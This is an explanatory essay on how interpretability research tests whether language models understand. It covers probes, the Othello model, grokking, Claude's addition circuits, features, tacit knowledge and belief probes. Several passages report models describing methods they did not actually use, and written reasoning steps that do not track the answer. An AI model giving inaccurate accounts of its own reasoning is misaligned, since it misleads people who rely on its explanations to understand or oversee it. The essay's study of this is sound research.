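A collection of successes also differs from an examination because it leaves out the failed attempts. A pupil who hands in 722 correct proofs has shown a great deal, but a teacher would judge the pupil differently depending on whether they made 800 attempts or a million and kept those that the computer accepted. Even a pupil who made a million attempts would need a good sense of what to try, because random strings of symbols almost never prove anything.

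### Which language habits the results exclude

Stored answers cannot explain these results, because they would not help with the problems that had new numbers, and nobody had written the answer to Erdős's problem before a model found it. The strongest models also cannot be responding mainly to familiar wording, at least in numerical science, where paraphrasing made no measurable difference. The evidence is weaker for subjects such as law and ethics. Reddy and Karmakar found the largest drops in performance in those two, but they tested older models on very few questions.

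A habit of method is harder to exclude. Someone with this habit applies a procedure to any numbers, as Benny applied his rules to any fraction, but does not check whether it suits the problem. Models with only this habit would have failed nearly all of Ran and colleagues' altered problems. Even the weakest configuration solved almost two-thirds of those whose originals it had solved, and the strongest solved 97 per cent. Yet habit is the most natural explanation when seven of nine configurations give the same wrong speed for the two balls, or when a model calculates with energy in a world where nothing suggests that energy is what decays. The models seem to fall back on habit when the unfamiliar condition is easy to overlook or the calculation has several steps.

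A model with real ability can also describe its method out of habit. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the problems in atmospheric science but named a method it had not used. When asked to explain an answer, a model may therefore correctly describe how problems of that kind are normally solved. That description is useful, but it may not match how the model solved that particular problem.

A model's success in mathematics does not show that it can do well in other subjects. A teacher can often infer one of a child's skills from another because the two usually go together. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument implies that nobody can assume the same of models without checking. Proofs are also unusual in that a computer can verify them, whereas no program can reliably mark an essay on the causes of a war.

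A behaviourist could still say that a model that proves a new theorem is recombining old habits. But, as with long multiplication, the behaviourist would have to explain what selects the steps and puts them in the right order. Watson could only guess at this from what a pupil said and did, whereas researchers can record every number in a language model's network while it works.

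## How language models produce an answer internally

A language model may have billions of adjustable numbers, which stay fixed after training. Each piece of text also produces a pattern of activity that passes through the network layer by layer. A complete record of all these numbers would not by itself explain an answer, just as a list of every nerve impulse in a pupil's brain would not explain the pupil's answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out what information these internal states carry and how they cause the network's outputs. Unlike Russell's examiner, they can change a state, ask exactly the same question again and see whether the answer changes. The model will not remember the first attempt, as a child would.

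### Reading internal states and changing them

Researchers read information out of a network with a probe, a small separate program. Suppose they want to know whether a model keeps track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They run many sentences through the model, record the activity in one layer as a list of numbers, x, and label each list. The simplest kind of probe learns a weight for each number in the list, w, and a constant, b, so that

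w · x + b

is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. If the probe also gets new sentences right, the layer contains information about whether the subject is plural.

A model may not use the information that probes find inside it, so Millière and Buckner call evidence from probes merely correlational. To find out whether a model relies on the information, researchers erase or reverse it and check whether the model's behavior changes. In a 2022 experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

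Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment that used both methods. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which a player traps the opponent's discs between two of their own and flips them over. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves. It did so even in games that began with an opening the researchers had excluded from its training, along with the quarter of all possible games that start that way. Using probes, the researchers could read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent.

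Li compared the model to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two people call out their moves, and begins to call out legal moves itself. Someone finds seeds on the crow's perch, laid out like the discs on the board. If that person rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new position, the crow must be using the seeds to choose its moves. The researchers similarly changed the model's internal state for a disc from black to white, and the model then named moves that were legal only on the altered board.

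Failing to find a state is weaker evidence than finding one. Li's team first tried simple probes of the kind described above, which did badly, and succeeded only with more complicated ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the information was present in a simple form, since simple probes work almost perfectly when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

A representation must be able to be wrong, so a state that carries information and affects the answer may still not represent anything. Millière and Buckner suggest a way to look for such errors. If a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, the probe reads "plural", and changing the state to "singular" corrects the verb, then the model probably misrepresented the subject as plural. Similarly, a teacher may want to know whether a pupil who answers "fifty-six" to six times nine has forgotten the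 product or misread the question as seven times eight.

### A small network that learned to add

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues published a study of a very small network they had trained only to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and, if the total was 113 or more, subtract 113. This is like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The researchers gave the network some of them with their answers, but did not give it the rule.

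The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on others, like a pupil who had memorised a list. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late improvement "grokking".

When they examined the network, they found that it was turning numbers into angles. On a circle with 113 steps, the number n corresponds to an angle of 360° × n/113. To add two numbers, the network combines their angles. If the total goes past a full turn, it comes round to the right place, so there is no need to subtract 113 separately. The network combines the angles with the rule that schools teach in trigonometry,

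cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching rule for sines. It then gives every possible answer c to the sum a + b a score:

score = cos(360° × (a + b − c)/113)

For 55 + 71 modulo 113, the correct answer, 13, gets the highest possible score of 1. But 12 and 14 both score 0.998, so a single circle hardly separates the right answer from its neighbours.

The network solves this with several circles that turn at different speeds. Suppose a second circle turns twenty times as fast as the first. On this circle, 12 scores 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998 because the circle makes almost exactly three full turns between 13 and 30. On the slow circle, 30 scores 0.59. If the network adds the two scores, the correct answer, 13, gets 2, while 12 gets 1.44, 30 gets 1.58, and no wrong answer gets more than 1.87. The real network combined five speeds.

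To find out when this method developed, the researchers ran two tests at various stages of training. In one, they disabled the parts of the network that carried out the method, to see how well it did from memory. In the other, they disabled everything else, to see how well the method did alone. They found that the network first memorised the sums, then formed the general method, and finally lost the memorised answers. Its scores on new sums became nearly perfect only in the last stage, so for a while anyone who judged the network by its answers would have underestimated what it had learned, as with Blodgett's rats.

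The network changed this way only because the researchers penalised large weights, which made a long list of separate answers harder to keep. Large language models can store much more, so their training pushes them less strongly towards a single method.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the internal states that led Claude 3.5 to answer 95 when it added 36 and 59. Beckmann and Queloz report that several mechanisms worked in parallel and together produced the answer. One estimated the total at about 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and a third computed the last two digits, 95.

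A rough estimate and a last digit can be enough to determine a sum. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart and 95 is the nearest. An estimate of 89 would wrongly give 85. A child who adds in columns and forgets to carry the one also gets 85, so an examiner could not tell from this mistake which method had gone wrong.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached its answer, it described the school method of adding six and nine, carrying the one and then adding the tens. A model can learn how people explain sums from the many descriptions of this method in human writing, while learning to do sums in some other way. Nothing in the training forces its explanation to match its method. GPT-5.5 likewise named a set of smoke curves that it had not used. Beckmann and Queloz note that Claude's step of working out the last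 digit and then the last two digits resembles carrying, but its explanation would still have misled anyone who relied on it to learn about the estimate.

The steps a model writes before it answers are better evidence of how it reached the answer than an explanation it gives afterwards, because they become part of the input it uses to produce the answer. But Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right. Some models did better after training on nonsensical steps. A teacher who gives marks for working assumes that a pupil's answer depends on the reasoning in it, but this assumption is less safe for a model.

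Studies of other models have also found that they add by combining many partial rules, rather than by recalling memorised sums or using the method taught in school. One rule determines whether the total is odd or even, another gives its last digit, and others place it within a wider or narrower range. A behaviourist could call each rule a habit, but only in the loose sense, since a rule about last digits applies to every pair of numbers.

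These findings are about addition, so they do not show how a model answers six times nine. It might have stored the product, as people do according to the triple-code model, or it might combine "ends in 4" with "is in the fifties". Researchers could investigate this by slightly disturbing the model's internal states and looking at its mistakes. If it has stored the table and the products compete, it should tend to give other products, such as 48 or 63, as people do. If it combines partial rules, it should also give numbers outside the table with only one correct digit, such as 44 or 53. Claude 3.5 is also old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may add differently.

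### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models can understand in some respects. They too take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three levels:

1. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which the same thing can appear.
2. Understanding of the state of the world connects concepts with one another to form facts.
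3. Principled understanding connects many facts through a general rule.

For six times nine, a model would reach the first level if "6 × 9", "six nines" and "six rows of nine" all produced the same internal state. It would reach the second if that state led to the answer fifty-four, and the third if the model got that answer by a method that also produced every other product.

The main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Researchers found a state in it that became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any language, when a text described the bridge without naming it, and when the model received a picture of it. Other bridges and landmarks activated the state weakly or not at all, so it was not just for bridges in general. When the researchers forced the state to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form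 was, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Researchers call such states features. They are hard to find because a network has more features than neurons, the units that make up its layers, so each neuron is part of many features. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce a layer's activity by combining a few items from a very long list. Many of these items, though not all, correspond to things people have words for.

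At the second level, one feature activates another, as when the feature for the bridge activates one for being in San Francisco. Some facts change while the model is working. The Othello model, for example, updated its record of the board after every move. The network that added with angles is the main example of the third level, since it replaced a list of separate sums with one method that covers them all.

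Beckmann and Queloz describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which general methods operate beside memorised answers and shallow shortcuts. Late in a game, for example, the Othello model seemed to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough when few moves remained. When asked which sport the basketball player Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 used at least two routes at once. The words "plays" and "sport" made it more likely to name any sport, and Jordan's name favoured basketball.

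Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate recitation from more general abilities across a whole model. They ranked the model's parts by whether small changes to them harmed its performance on many different texts or only a few. When they removed the parts that mattered for only a few texts, the model became much worse at reciting passages word for word and at answering factual questions from memory. It largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. This is good evidence that recitation and more general abilities rely to some extent on different parts of a model.

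A model can also have a general method that doesn't determine its answer. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly follows the form of an argument, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". But if the premises are absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions", other mechanisms that respond to the content can override it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument. People, too, judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion.

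Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we cannot tell, even from broad success, whether a model relies on unifying principles or on many shortcuts, and that models therefore deserve less trust than people, who look for a few principles to explain many facts. The first claim is a little too strong. A well-chosen question can provide some evidence about the mechanism, for example by changing a condition so that the standard method gives a predictable wrong answer. The comparison is also too generous to people, since Benny, for one, was content with rules that did not agree with each other.

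They also accept that training fixes a model's methods, so a model may have understood one principle without being able to find a new one while it answers. Their evidence was that models did poorly on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. That evidence is now out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, reported a score of 97.5 per cent on the first version of the test, though the score does not show how the model found the rules.

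### One common cause or fifty habits

Suppose a teacher knows fifty ways to ask for the product of six and nine, such as asking for "nine sixes", the number of chairs in six rows of nine, or the price of six £9 tickets. One pupil answers all fifty from the same piece of knowledge, while another has learned a separate reply to each. Both pupils give the same answers, so the teacher cannot tell them apart by asking any of these questions.

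Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains how researchers could tell two such systems apart. She adapts the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. A traditional computer program has explicit knowledge of a rule if someone has written the rule into it and the program looks it up. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule. This is a weak condition because the same answers fit many rules, as Wittgenstein's examples showed. Tacit knowledge comes between the two. Nobody can simply read the rule off the system, but one internal state or mechanism is the common cause of all the answers that the rule covers.

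Researchers can test whether the fifty answers come from one internal state or fifty separate habits by altering a state and seeing which answers change. If one state is behind all fifty, altering it should let a researcher change them all at once, perhaps to fifty-six, without affecting the answers about seven eights or the capital of France. If the system has fifty separate habits, altering one will change only one answer.

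Budding finds some evidence for common causes in experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer answered a question correctly, then restored it piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. They then rewrote what seemed to be the stored fact, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change usually carried over to questions with different wording and left most unrelated facts unchanged. When the researchers changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model even produced text in which people walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

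Davies himself doubted that networks could have tacit knowledge. He required all the inputs that a rule covers to share some property that sends them to the same mechanism, but a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding requires only that inputs with similar meanings get similar representations. This weaker requirement seems reasonable, since the edits to GPT-J carried over from one wording to another.

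A more serious difficulty is that Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) could edit a fact roughly as well in other places, including some where it did not appear to be stored. A successful edit therefore does not show where the fact was stored. Budding accepts that a fact may be spread over several layers and calls the evidence preliminary.

She also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. People who follow a rule of grammar may lack the concepts needed to state it, and may be able to use it only for making sentences. Even if tacit knowledge is knowledge, it need not be understanding. A boy who has memorised the table might answer all fifty questions by turning each one into "six times nine" and recalling the rest of the line. His memory of that line would be the common cause of his answers, so the test would rule out fifty separate habits but leave open the possibility of one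 shared habit. To rule out the shared habit, researchers would need to find a mechanism that connects six nines with other products, such as seven nines.

### What would count as a belief inside a model

A state that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may not be a belief that the tower is there. People reveal their beliefs in many ways, including by what they bet on. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that one can offer a model a dollar for being right, but it cannot collect the money and may not want it. They also thought that models did too little besides produce text for their behaviour to reveal much. That was more convincing before models began to work as agents. They therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and set four conditions that it should meet:

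1. Accuracy: on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, the state marks mostly true sentences as true.
2. Coherence: the marks are consistent. If "six nines are fifty-four" counts as true, so should "nine sixes are fifty-four", and "six nines are not fifty-four" should count as false.
3. Uniformity: researchers can read the marks in the same way whether the sentences are about sums, cities or people.
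4. Use: the model relies on the marks when it decides what to output.

The better a state meets these conditions, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

They argue that accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found what a model believes. Researchers have to test accuracy on sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe that seems to detect truth may therefore be detecting one of those properties instead. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model should not accept both. However, what most people in the West believe is also fairly coherent, so a probe could pass this test by tracking their beliefs rather than the model's.

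In an earlier experiment, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes can fail on negated sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that accurately distinguished true sentences from false ones, but their sentences included none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added such negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. So would a probe that detected only whether the words in a sentence belong together, because it would classify a sentence and its negation the same way and always get one of them wrong. Probes that another team had trained to detect coherence also failed on negations.

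These results discredit the probes but do not show that the models had no beliefs. The simple probes for black and white discs also failed on the Othello model, even though it was tracking the board.

The accuracy condition seems to rule out a model like Russell's imaginary person who is always wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein defend the condition as a practical starting point. They expect true beliefs to help explain why models perform so well, and think researchers can look for false beliefs once they have a reliable method. But a state that marked every truth as false would contain as much information as one that marked every truth as true, and researchers could make their readings accurate by swapping the labels. Only the fourth condition can show which label is right. If strengthening a mark makes the model more likely to assert the sentence, the mark means something like "true".

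### Objections to judging models by their mechanisms

Russell's calculating machine poses a problem for anyone who equates understanding with having the right mechanism. Its gears carry out a general method for finding any product, so it seems to reach the highest of Beckmann and Queloz's three levels of understanding. They could answer that the network learned its method from examples, whereas engineers built the machine's method into it. But then an exact copy of the network that engineers assembled by hand would not understand addition, although it would work the same way.

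Their better answer is that each of their levels builds on the one below. The machine has no concept of a number that it could use for anything except calculating. The same is true of the small network, so by this standard it has not understood addition either. A large model would have a stronger claim to understanding if the mechanism that gives it fifty-four were connected to the ones it uses to count chairs and share out sweets. Searle would not accept even this, because he could work out all the sines and cosines by hand without knowing what they were for. How one interprets a mechanism therefore depends partly on one's theory of meaning.

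The methods also give an incomplete picture that depends on researchers' choices. Critics of sparse autoencoders have found that the features these produce are sometimes only statistical artefacts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, discuss another difficulty, feature splitting, in which researchers find a single feature with one setting and several more specific ones with another. Williams and colleagues do not think either division has to be the correct one. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, and researchers can likewise divide a network in different ways for different purposes.

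This advice is sensible for most purposes, but it complicates the search for a common cause. If one researcher finds a single state behind fifty answers and another divides that state into ten, they may disagree about whether the model has one piece of knowledge or ten habits. They can still agree about what happens when they alter the network. If the fifty answers always change together, it would be misleading to call them separate habits, no matter how many parts the researchers have named.

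Williams and colleagues also object to replacing the study of behaviour with the study of mechanisms. Researchers must know what a model does before they can explain how it does it, and its mistakes are often the best clue. For example, the wrong speed that most model configurations gave for the two rolling balls suggests what kind of mechanism to look for.

Finally, an adult who knows the multiplication table probably also answers six times nine by recalling fifty-four, while other products compete with it, rather than by multiplying. If asked how she got the answer, she might say that six tens are sixty and take away six. That is a good reason for the answer but not how she reached it, and she may still understand multiplication well. Finding a stored product inside a model would therefore not show that the model lacks understanding, because it might also be able to work the product out.

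Researchers could test this by suppressing the model's stored answer to six times nine and asking again. If the model still reached fifty-four by adding nine to forty-five, it would resemble the stroke patient BOO, who could add although she had lost her multiplication facts.
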